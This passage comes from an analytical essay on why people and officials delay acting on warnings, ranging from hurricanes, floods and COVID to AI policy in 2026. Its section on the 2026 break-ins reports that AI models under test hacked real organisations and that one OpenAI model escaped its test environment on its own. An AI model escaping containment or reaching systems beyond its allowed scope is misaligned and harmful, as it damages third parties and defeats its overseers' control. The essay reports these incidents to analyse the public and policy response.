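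Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people facing real hurricanes behave differently from people imagining them. In Huang's 17 studies of real evacuations that measured earlier hurricane experience, its average correlation with leaving was only 0.02. Experience may hardly have mattered, or some residents may have learned from it that they were vulnerable and others that they were safe, so that the effects cancelled out.

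Participants in the experiments were often told the odds, which made a lucky escape irrelevant to judging the danger. Outside experiments, people seldom know the odds, and escaping unharmed many times is some evidence that the danger is small. Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations failed to learn. That is probably true, but investigators look for near misses after a disaster, and few people record those that no disaster followed.

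### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how people respond to an ambiguous sign of danger in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. After six minutes the smoke made it hard to see.

Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) went to report it. Other students sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing, and only one in ten of those students reported it. In eight further groups, all three people were real participants. If each had behaved as he would have alone, the chance that at least one of the three would report the smoke was

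1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Somebody did so in three of the eight groups, or 38%.

The students who stayed put said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been brave or embarrassed. Some took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had seen the others looking calm and taken this as a sign that nothing was wrong. The samples were small, but the difference between 75% and 10% is too large to put down to chance.

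### Whether AI needs a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, built on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that a fire alarm lets everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't give people that assurance.

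Yudkowsky argued that there would be no agreed sign, years before advanced AI arrived, after which a respectable person could worry about it in public. Each advance would be ambiguous, and people would explain it away by pointing to what machines still could not do. He also argued that experts could not be relied on to notice in time. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone waiting for such a sign before starting work on safety was in effect deciding never to start.

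In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who led a survey of AI researchers, doubted that fire alarms work as Eliezer Yudkowsky had described. People often hear an alarm and sit still until they smell smoke or see others moving, and they often escape fires without any alarm. She also doubted that fear of embarrassment is the main thing holding people back. If it is not, people do not need one dramatic event before they take AI risk seriously. Surveys, public statements by respected people and smaller incidents could each make concern a little more acceptable.

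They disagree about why the students stayed in their seats. The students needed permission to leave if they were afraid of looking silly, but if they believed the smoke was steam, they needed better information, and one person saying "that's smoke" might have been enough. What the students told Latané and Darley supports the second explanation, although people are not always aware of their embarrassment or willing to admit it.

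An official hurricane evacuation order, like a fire alarm, reaches everyone in the zone, and it is among the best predictors of whether people leave. But people also leave without one. PreventionWeb reports that in a survey about Hurricane Irma, almost half of those who evacuated lived outside the areas under mandatory orders. The preliminary analysis found signs of confusion about who had to go, so some of them may have thought the orders covered them.

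Events since 2021 have mostly supported Grace's view that people can worry in public. By September 2026, Hubinger and Amodei could voice their fears while working at Anthropic, and most Americans could tell a pollster that they were worried too, though no single alarm had come first. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that an alarm is meant to make people act, and that hardly anyone has. But if people can now say they are worried and still do little, embarrassment is probably not the main obstacle to action.

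### Does distance cause inaction?

Another popular explanation is that people fail to act because a hazard feels far away. Psychologists call this psychological distance. An event can seem remote because it lies far in the future, happens somewhere else, affects other people or may never happen. On this account, making a slow or abstract danger feel closer would lead people to act on it.

Most tests of this question concern climate change. In *Local Warming* (2011), Li, Johnson and Zaval found that people who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more strongly in global warming and gave more money to a charity working on it, even though one warm day is almost no evidence about the climate. Measured temperatures have only a small effect. In *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012), Egan and Mullin matched American poll answers to local weather records. For every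 3.1°F that the past week had been above normal, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the wider evidence and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close to home. Experiments that made it feel closer did not reliably lead people to do more about it, and some people who thought it distant acted anyway. This is strong evidence against distance as a general explanation, but it does not prove that distance never matters, since people who already think a hazard is close have little distance left to remove.

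Studies of storms and floods also find that the effect of a disaster on people fades with time. The economist Justin Gallagher found that Americans bought more flood insurance after a flood, in a pattern best explained by people learning from the flood and then forgetting it. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years and found that they judged storm risk mainly by recent or imminent events, and that few made their homes more storm-proof.

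In the survey reported in *Identification of maladaptive behavioural patterns in response to extreme weather events*, about 90% of respondents said they had taken some precaution, such as tying down loose objects, before the storm Vaia struck Italy in 2018. Only 31% took any in the months after it. Part of that drop is sensible, because some precautions, such as pruning trees, don't need repeating within a few months.

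People can also learn from a disaster they only hear about. Gallagher found that communities that had not flooded, but shared a television market with ones that had, increased their insurance at about a third of the rate of the flooded communities. This suggests that news of a harm caused by AI could lead people who had seen nothing themselves to act, though less than the victims would, and perhaps not for long.

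### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, three leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while being tested for hacking ability. The disclosures are the closest thing so far to a test of how people respond to a near miss with advanced AI.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. They turned out to be OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this was the second time OpenAI's models had broken out, and that OpenAI's staff did not know until Hugging Face reported the hack. At the end of the month, OpenAI added that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

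Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its own models, Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed another in August. Its testers had told a model to attack a made-up company, and the model attacked a real one whose website had the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute found further cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

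Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because of a mistake in setting up the tests, which both companies traced to the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI's model, by contrast, got out of its test environment on its own, as Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) explains. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), experts said the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were not equally serious.

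Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as proof of danger and made it one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown. A less alarming interpretation is that testers removed a model's safeguards and told it to hack something, and it did. That fits Meta's case well but OpenAI's poorly, because nobody had intended OpenAI's model to reach the internet. Gan, an outside commentator, told Chan that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should not be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended. Gan wanted better governance of the organisations that run the models.

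Even on the relaxed reading, the models could break into real companies, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed. This is good evidence for the first claim in a typical AI warning, which is about what present models can do. It is weaker evidence that they will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on what they would do outside a test and how well everyone else could defend themselves.

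People could also draw opposite lessons from the same facts without making a mistake. The expected number of serious harms in a year is

break-ins per year × share of break-ins that do serious harm

In an invented example, someone expects one break-in every ten years and thinks half of them will do serious harm, so they expect 0.05 serious harms a year. After five break-ins without serious harm, a standard rule for learning from a short record might lower their estimate of the chance that a break-in does serious harm to about one in seven. But they now also have to expect break-ins far more often, and even at one a year, the expected number of serious harms rises to about 0.14 a year. Someone who had always expected five break-ins a year would learn only that each is less likely to do serious harm, so their expected number would fall from 2.5 to about 0.7 a year. The calculation assumes that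 future models will be no more dangerous than the ones that got out, which the people giving the warnings deny.

The companies' accounts supported both of Dillon's readings. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, which sounds like a system that works, though the rate means little without knowing how many of those runs gave the model any route to the outside. The accounts also said that two of the three victims never noticed, which sounds like luck. Nobody seems to have tested which of these facts people remember. If the hurricane experiments carry over to AI, people who remember the low rate should now be less worried than if they had never heard of the incidents.

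Polls cannot settle whether the break-ins changed public opinion. Pew's June survey ended before the first disclosure. The main September polls asked different questions, and people answered them after Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it. YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly, but the break-ins were only one of several possible causes. Most people also learned of the break-ins only from the news, and their own chatbots behaved the same as before.

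The clearest changes came from people who worked close to the problem. The AI Security Institute began building new controls on when models under test can reach the internet, and monitoring meant to stop attacks in progress. Irregular started work on new testing standards, and OpenAI joined it in writing a guide to containing models. These are sensible and fairly cheap precautions. Claims Journal expected the breaches to also intensify US government safety efforts, but the government's first responses that autumn were a dismissal from Trump and a promised Senate bill.

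Three years earlier, Shrishak (2023) had proposed in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* that AI developers report near misses so that others could learn how serious accidents were averted. The existing lists of AI incidents relied on press reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. A duty to report would have only partly helped in July, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

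## Why officials delay after they have been warned

Officials often hear of a danger hours, months or years before they ask the public to act. Sometimes they delay because they do not believe the warning, as people tend to assume, but an official can fully believe it and still have reasons to wait.

### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | How officials behave if it is right | What would make them act sooner |
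|---|---|---|
| They do not believe the warning | They skip even cheap precautions that nobody would notice | Better evidence |
| They fear blame for a needless alarm | They prepare quietly but put off anything public | A rule that triggers the alarm automatically |
| Voters do not reward prevention | They spend little for years, then pay generously after a disaster | Voters who notice prevention, or somebody else's money |
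| Nobody is clearly responsible | They wait for one another and argue afterwards about whose job it was | One person with the duty and power to decide |
| Safety competes with another aim | They take the precautions that cost that aim least | A way to protect both, such as a rival who also slows down |

Several of these can be true of the same official on the same day. They also differ in how unreasonable they make the delay look. Fear of blame, for example, can hold back a perfectly well-informed person. Suppose a needless alarm would do an official's career harm *F* and a disaster without an alarm would do it harm *M*. If the official cares only about blame, it pays to raise the alarm when the probability of disaster, *p*, satisfies

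*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a needless alarm is a quarter as damaging to an official as a missed disaster, the official waits until the probability passes 20%. Under the cost-loss rule, a household with a lot to lose might sensibly leave at 1%, so the two could agree on the forecast and still disagree about when to evacuate. If the disaster would come after the official has left office, the damage to the official from missing it (*M*) may be close to zero, and even a very high probability may not be enough to make the official act.

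### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on prevention comes from American presidential elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election returns with records of disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

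By those figures, a president who spends $1 million on preparedness saves the country about $15 million and gains no votes. The estimate is an average over past spending, so it may not hold for every levee, or for a budget ten times as large. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) offers some support for the finding about relief. It found that Germany's governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in areas that received aid after the Elbe flood of 2002, and kept about a quarter of that gain at the next election.

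Later work has challenged the idea that voters cannot think ahead. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing information and misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters. This finding is more hopeful, because a government can more easily tell people what a levee saves than change their character. But people who support a policy in a survey may not vote for the politician who funded it.

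*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even fully rational voters may fail to reward prevention, because they cannot easily tell a necessary project from a wasteful one that benefits the politician's friends. Relief is easier to judge because everyone can see the flooded houses. The basic finding that prevention wins few votes still stands, but it doesn't necessarily show that voters are irrational.

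### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, forecast dangerous rain for the Valencia region days ahead. On 28 October, the University of Valencia cancelled the next day's classes. The regional government, which runs the region's emergency services, acted much more slowly.

| Time on 29 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7.30 am | AEMET raises its warning to red, the highest level, for parts of the province |
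| About 1 pm | Carlos Mazón, the regional president, says he expects the storm to ease by about 6 pm |
| Mid-afternoon | The regional government asks the army's emergency unit for help around the inland town of Utiel |
| 5 pm | The region's emergency committee meets |
| 6.43 pm | The river authority reports by email that 1,686 cubic metres of water a second are coming down the Poyo ravine |
| 8.11 pm | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones, telling people to avoid travel |

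The floods killed at least 229 people in the province. By 8.11 many of them were dead or trapped in garages, cars and ground-floor rooms. The alert did not mention water or tell people to get upstairs. German officials had given similarly poor advice in the 2021 floods.

The process failed between the forecast and the order. The weather agency AEMET gave the committee more than 12 hours' notice of extreme rain, but a rain forecast does not show which ravine will overflow. The regional government complained that the river authority had sent it no reading for the Poyo ravine between about 4.15 and 6.43 p.m. The authority answered that its measurements were available online throughout and that its head was in the meeting. Both bodies could have been right, but nobody had taken on the task of monitoring the ravine.

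Disbelief explains part of the delay, since Mazón expected the storm to weaken. He joined the committee only after eight, following a long lunch with a journalist. Unclear responsibility explains more. The national government runs AEMET and the river authority, the region issues the alerts, and each later accused the other of failing. Witnesses told the investigating judge that committee members spent time on the alert's wording and on whether they could legally order people to stay indoors. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies, first said she had learned of the phone-alert system only that evening, then corrected herself.

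Weak rewards for prevention can hardly explain the delay on the day itself, because sending a message to every phone costs almost nothing. Waiting did not protect Mazón's career either, since he announced his resignation a year later.

### The Texas Hill Country, 4 July 2025

In Texas, officials made the most important decisions years before the flood. Kerr County lies along the upper Guadalupe River, where a flood in 1987 killed ten teenagers leaving a church camp. When county commissioners discussed a system of river gauges and sirens in 2016, one called the idea "a little extravagant for Kerr County". The county then asked the state for a grant of about $1 million and did not get it. In 2021 it received about $10 million in federal pandemic money and spent most of it on other things, mainly radios for the sheriff and emergency crews.

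The commissioners knew that the river killed people, so disbelief is a poor explanation for their delay. Rob Kelly, who led the county government, told the New York Times after the flood that "taxpayers won't pay for it". His comment is an example of the problem Healy and Malhotra described.

The sirens were probably a good buy. Suppose a flood this bad had a 2% chance of happening each year. Over 20 years the chance of at least one would be

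1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $1 million warning system would be worth its cost even if it saved only one person in such a flood. Upkeep would add to that cost, and sirens might not have woken people in riverside cabins. Comfort, a town downstream, sounded sirens and reported no deaths, but it also had more time to respond.

At 1.18 pm on 3 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch that covered Kerr County. The next morning it issued a flash flood warning at 1.14 am, which triggered phone alerts in the area, and a flash flood emergency, its gravest warning, at 4.03 am. The flood killed more than 130 people across the region, most of them in Kerr County. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

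In this case the forecasters gave warning, but local officials were slow to pass it on. At 4.22 am a firefighter asked the county dispatcher to send an alert through the local phone system telling people in the village of Hunt to find higher ground. In a recording that the television station KSAT obtained, the dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received the alert about an hour later and others only after 10 am. The county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep until about 5.30 am.

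The dispatcher believed the firefighter but lacked the authority to act, and the people who had it were in bed, so the delay could happen without anyone doubting the warning. Once people had died, politicians could win credit for prevention, and that September the state passed and funded laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and better emergency plans at camps.

### The lost month of February 2020

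Officials have a few hours to respond to a flood, but in early 2020 most governments had weeks to respond to the new coronavirus. The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether the virus was an international emergency. On 30 January the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, which was then the highest alert under international health rules. At that point it knew of 98 cases and no deaths in the 18 affected countries outside China.

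In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) judged that the WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier, but it blamed governments more. Most of them chose to "wait and see", and the panel called February 2020 a "lost month", when they could still have contained many outbreaks. Many began to act in earnest only after 11 March, when the WHO had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and first called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal force under the rules, but these governments recognised it and responded to it after ignoring the formal emergency declaration.

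The panel credited China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam with aggressive efforts to contain the virus. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, when the country had four known cases, and had approved a test by early February. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, South Korea had changed its laws to let officials approve tests quickly in an emergency. Several of the other countries had dealt with SARS in 2003.

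Experience had given these governments laws, laboratories and people whose job was to respond, which made it easier to act early. It may also have made them more likely to believe the warning, but the comparison cannot separate these effects. New Zealand's response shows that experience was not essential, because the country had not had a large SARS outbreak.

President Trump's recorded interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward are rare evidence of what a leader privately believed about a hazard. On 7 February 2020, Trump told Woodward that the coronavirus was "deadly stuff" and worse than a severe flu. Weeks later, he was comparing it to the flu in public. In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play it down because he did not want to create a panic. Without the recordings, most people would have attributed his public remarks to disbelief.

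### What legislators say they believe about AI

Nobody has comparable recordings about AI, and the surveys of officials are patchy. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which local policymakers expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans grew to a majority between the two surveys. These officials mostly worried about harms other than the loss of control that Coxon and Hubinger fear, and the surveys are now old.

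Security specialists sound more alarmed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years and superintelligence soon after. A sizeable minority feared that humans would lose control of it. But 111 respondents to a survey on AI and security are unlikely to be typical of legislators.

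*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, is a rough study of public statements by members of Congress. It used one language model to search for what every member had said about AI and another to score the results. Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. Language models make mistakes at this kind of scoring, and a member who is silent may be worried, indifferent or waiting for the party leadership.

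ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in September 2024. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 126 direct briefings to parliamentarians, 42% of whom were members of the House of Commons. Elsewhere, the group says it often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risk from AI and who left supporting its campaign.

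If that is typical, some officials delay because the warning never reached them, not because they rejected it. In Lindell and Perry's terms, this would be a failure of reception. But the campaigners have reason to remember their successes, lawmakers who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing a statement commits them to very little.

Ministers may say they accept that a hazard is possible and still do nothing drastic. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but stressed how much experts disagreed (Narayan, 2025). When asked in February 2026 how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute. Someone who thought the danger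 was a hoax would not answer this way, but any minister could safely say the same.

### How governments have responded to AI warnings

Trump has given two independent reasons for refusing to slow AI down. The first is disbelief in the danger. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The second is a competing aim. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", which would be a reason to keep going even if he thought the danger was real.

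His administration's actions suggest that he accepts some warnings and not others. Garekar reports that he signed an order in June that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. But that same month the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks, fearing that people could bypass their protections against hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in what officials said and did to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing such concerns.

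Officials acted when a company showed them an existing AI capability that could soon do harm, but they have been much less willing to act on predictions about superintelligence. Of the three claims in an AI warning, they seem to have accepted the one about current models and either rejected the one about catastrophe or put off dealing with it.

The ban also showed that no one was clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous model. The White House had to use export control law because no AI safety law gave anyone that power. David Sacks told the companies that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. Amodei had said that no company could slow down alone and that governments must coordinate. Each was asking the other to act, much as the authorities in Valencia did, although Amodei at least explained why acting alone would not work.

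Since then the administration has relied on promises. After Trump met the companies' leaders in September, six firms signed four commitments on audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes these as continued self-regulation. In December the firms agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each must hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

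These precautions are what one would expect from someone who wants some safety without losing much ground in the race with China. Someone who didn't believe in the danger at all would do less, unless they wanted to calm voters before the midterms.

Congress has been even slower. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, senators told reporters that Senate proposals, including a "kill switch" bill and a ban on superintelligence, were not moving either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called AI a top priority and said that nobody needed to panic. Republican leaders then let members go home for the last part of September.

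By 4 December, three serious AI bills had been proposed, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

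The bills became stronger after an election in which few people based their vote on AI, so electoral reward doesn't fully explain the change. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, nearly two-thirds of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. But legislators can also see that almost nobody lost a seat over the issue.

Disagreement about remedies has delayed bills too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but still judged it harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Using votes for the bill to measure belief in the danger would have wrongly counted him as a sceptic.

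Although Congress has not acted, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. State legislators hear the same warnings as members of Congress, but they are not held responsible for the race with China, and in these states one party can pass a bill alone. These laws are a good reason to doubt that officials in general disbelieve the warnings.

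The European Union's delay of part of its AI Act is little evidence about whether it believes AI could cause a catastrophe. The Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems from August 2026, but an amendment moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready, and European leaders also worried about competitiveness. The delay shows that Europe was willing to trade some protection for other aims. However, the postponed duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and the Act's separate duties for the most powerful general models already applied.

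Talks with China are a better test of Trump's second reason. If he is holding back because he fears losing the race, he should be interested in a deal that slows both countries. After a summit in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. A president who thought every AI danger imaginary would have little reason to discuss guardrails, but talking commits him to little, and he may have had hackers or weapons in mind. Agreeing to a limit on training that inspectors could check would be much stronger evidence.

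### The evidence dilemma

Officials who wait for more evidence about AI may be struggling with a hard choice rather than avoiding a decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by about a hundred experts, calls their problem an "evidence dilemma". AI can gain abilities so quickly that governments must weigh a risk before scientists have much evidence about it. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, the harm may arrive before they have any defence.

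A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can impose a rule now or wait a year, by which time it will know whether the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *C* the cost of the rule, *L* the loss that the rule would prevent, and *q* the chance that a real danger does its damage during the year of waiting. Waiting is better if

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *q* × *L*

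The left side is what the government expects to save by not imposing a needless rule. The right side is the damage it expects to suffer while it waits. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the rule costs $10 billion and the loss would be $1 trillion, waiting saves an expected $9 billion. When *q* is 5%, the expected damage is $5 billion, so waiting is the better choice. When *q* is 20%, the expected damage is $20 billion, so the government should act now. The two sides are equal when *q* is 9%.

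Two officials who agree on how likely the danger is can therefore disagree about waiting if they differ on how soon it would strike. Amodei's warning gave 6 to 12 months, which implies a high *q*. Someone who expects decades of slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will put *q* near zero. The calculation also makes two optimistic assumptions, that the rule works and that a year will bring a clear answer.

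Officials can have good reasons to wait. Early rules can aim at the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Early rules can also rest on a bad forecast, like Hinton's about radiologists. Rules cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, which is the serious part of Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. Once an agency exists to enforce a rule, both the rule and the agency are hard to remove.

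Waiting for evidence makes sense only if a government can act quickly once the evidence comes. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day a clear danger appeared, most of its protections would not take effect for another year and a half, though the Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost at once. A legislator unsure about the danger could reasonably vote for that power now and leave the expensive rules for later, just as officials in 1976 could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine. The legislator could also reasonably vote now to require companies to report incidents, since the reports would supply some of the evidence people say they are waiting for.

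Secrecy makes the dilemma worse. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting new models. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means outsiders cannot check what officials know or whether they are using that knowledge.

### Telling disbelief from incentive

An official's public statements are poor evidence of what the official believes, as Trump's conversations with Woodward showed. Behaviour is a better guide when either the evidence of a hazard or the official's incentives change while the other stays the same.

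The announcement of Mythos in April comes closest to a case in which only the evidence changed. Officials took the risk of hacking more seriously afterward, even though the race with China continued, which suggests that many had genuinely doubted the risk. But the announcement also increased the blame they would face if a foreseeable attack succeeded, so fear of blame may explain some of the change.

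Researchers could test the effect of incentives by studying legislators who have announced their retirement. These legislators read the same briefings as before but no longer need votes or donations. If they begin to support AI safety bills more often than similar colleagues who are running again, incentives were holding them back. If their votes stay the same, disbelief becomes a more likely explanation, though party loyalty could produce the same result.

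Precautions that voters won't notice also help show what an official believes. An official who calls the danger a hoax on television but pays to harden the department's systems against AI-driven attacks probably believes at least part of the warning. An official who turns down free protection probably doesn't believe any of it.

Confidential surveys would help most in finding out why officials delay. Researchers could ask legislators how likely they think various AI disasters are, how likely they think their colleagues would say they are, and whether they would support a particular bill if the vote were secret. If many expected serious harm but would vote for the bill only in secret, that would suggest they feared blame or losing votes. If most thought the risk was near zero even in private, the people warning them would first need to produce better evidence. Legislators who thought the risk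 was high but would still oppose the bill in a secret vote might think it is a bad bill.

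## How to describe rising AI capability without overclaiming

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described to *Discover* magazine a bind familiar to anyone who warns of a slow hazard. Scientists owe the public the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want people to act. That requires news coverage, which pushes them to offer "scary scenarios" and keep quiet about their doubts. Schneider said each scientist had to balance being effective against being honest, and he hoped to be both.

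People who warn about AI have to choose how vivid to make their warnings. Some believe only a vivid message moves anyone, and they can point to Shumer's essay, which reached tens of millions of people in a day. Others remember the exaggerated language of 2023 and 2024 and think each overstatement makes the next warning harder to believe.

### What vivid messages achieve

In the largest test, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 messages and exercises about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message that described the consequences in frightening terms did the most to make people willing to share information on social media, but people who read it did slightly less of a tedious online task that paid for planting real trees. Shumer's essay may similarly have spread fast without getting many readers to do anything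 difficult.

Frightening messages can also put some people off. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) found that a dire message made students more sceptical of global warming if they believed strongly that the world is just. Its samples were small, and the much larger body of research on fear found that frightening messages help a little on average.

It is uncertain whether overstatement does lasting damage. Tornado studies disagree about whether false alarms matter, and in a British forecasting game, a long run of false alarms reduced what players would pay for protection by less than a tenth. Exaggeration probably attracts attention more than it prompts action, and probably reduces trust without destroying it.

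### Stating the chance

Forecasters can also state how likely the event is. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked students to run a road maintenance company. Each evening the students saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze.

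Under the cost-loss rule, salting is worth the cost when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. A student who knew only the forecast low of 35°F could not tell whether the chance was above 17%. Some students also saw the probability of freezing, and others got advice on whether to salt, much like an official warning.

Students shown the probability were more likely to salt when they should have and to hold back when salting was a waste. They also trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, students with an ordinary forecast grew reluctant to act, but seeing the probability reduced this effect.

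LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 experiment on false alarms used a similar task, in which every group got advice on salting. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often students followed the advice or how good their decisions were, but adding the probability of freezing improved both. One reason may be that a mild night doesn't make a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing look wrong.

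This is encouraging for honest forecasters, but the students' probabilities came from weather models with long track records, and Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction has no such record behind it. People who warn about AI would do better to give probabilities for results that somebody will measure soon, such as the best model's score on a particular test next year.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes experts look weak, as many of them fear. Its five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, showed 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. When a figure came with a numerical range, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, if at all. Trust fell more when the uncertainty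 was stated only vaguely, as a remark that the true figure might be higher or lower.

*Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Howe et al., 2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when they gave a best and worst case for sea-level rise. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full damage impossible to predict. Much of the uncertainty about AI also can't be expressed as a best and worst case, so people who warn about AI may be trusted less if they are completely candid about it.

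### Describing the consequences

After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the US National Weather Service began adding the expected damage to some of its tornado warnings. Meteorologists call these impact-based warnings. The idea is that people can picture a roof coming off more easily than a wind speed.

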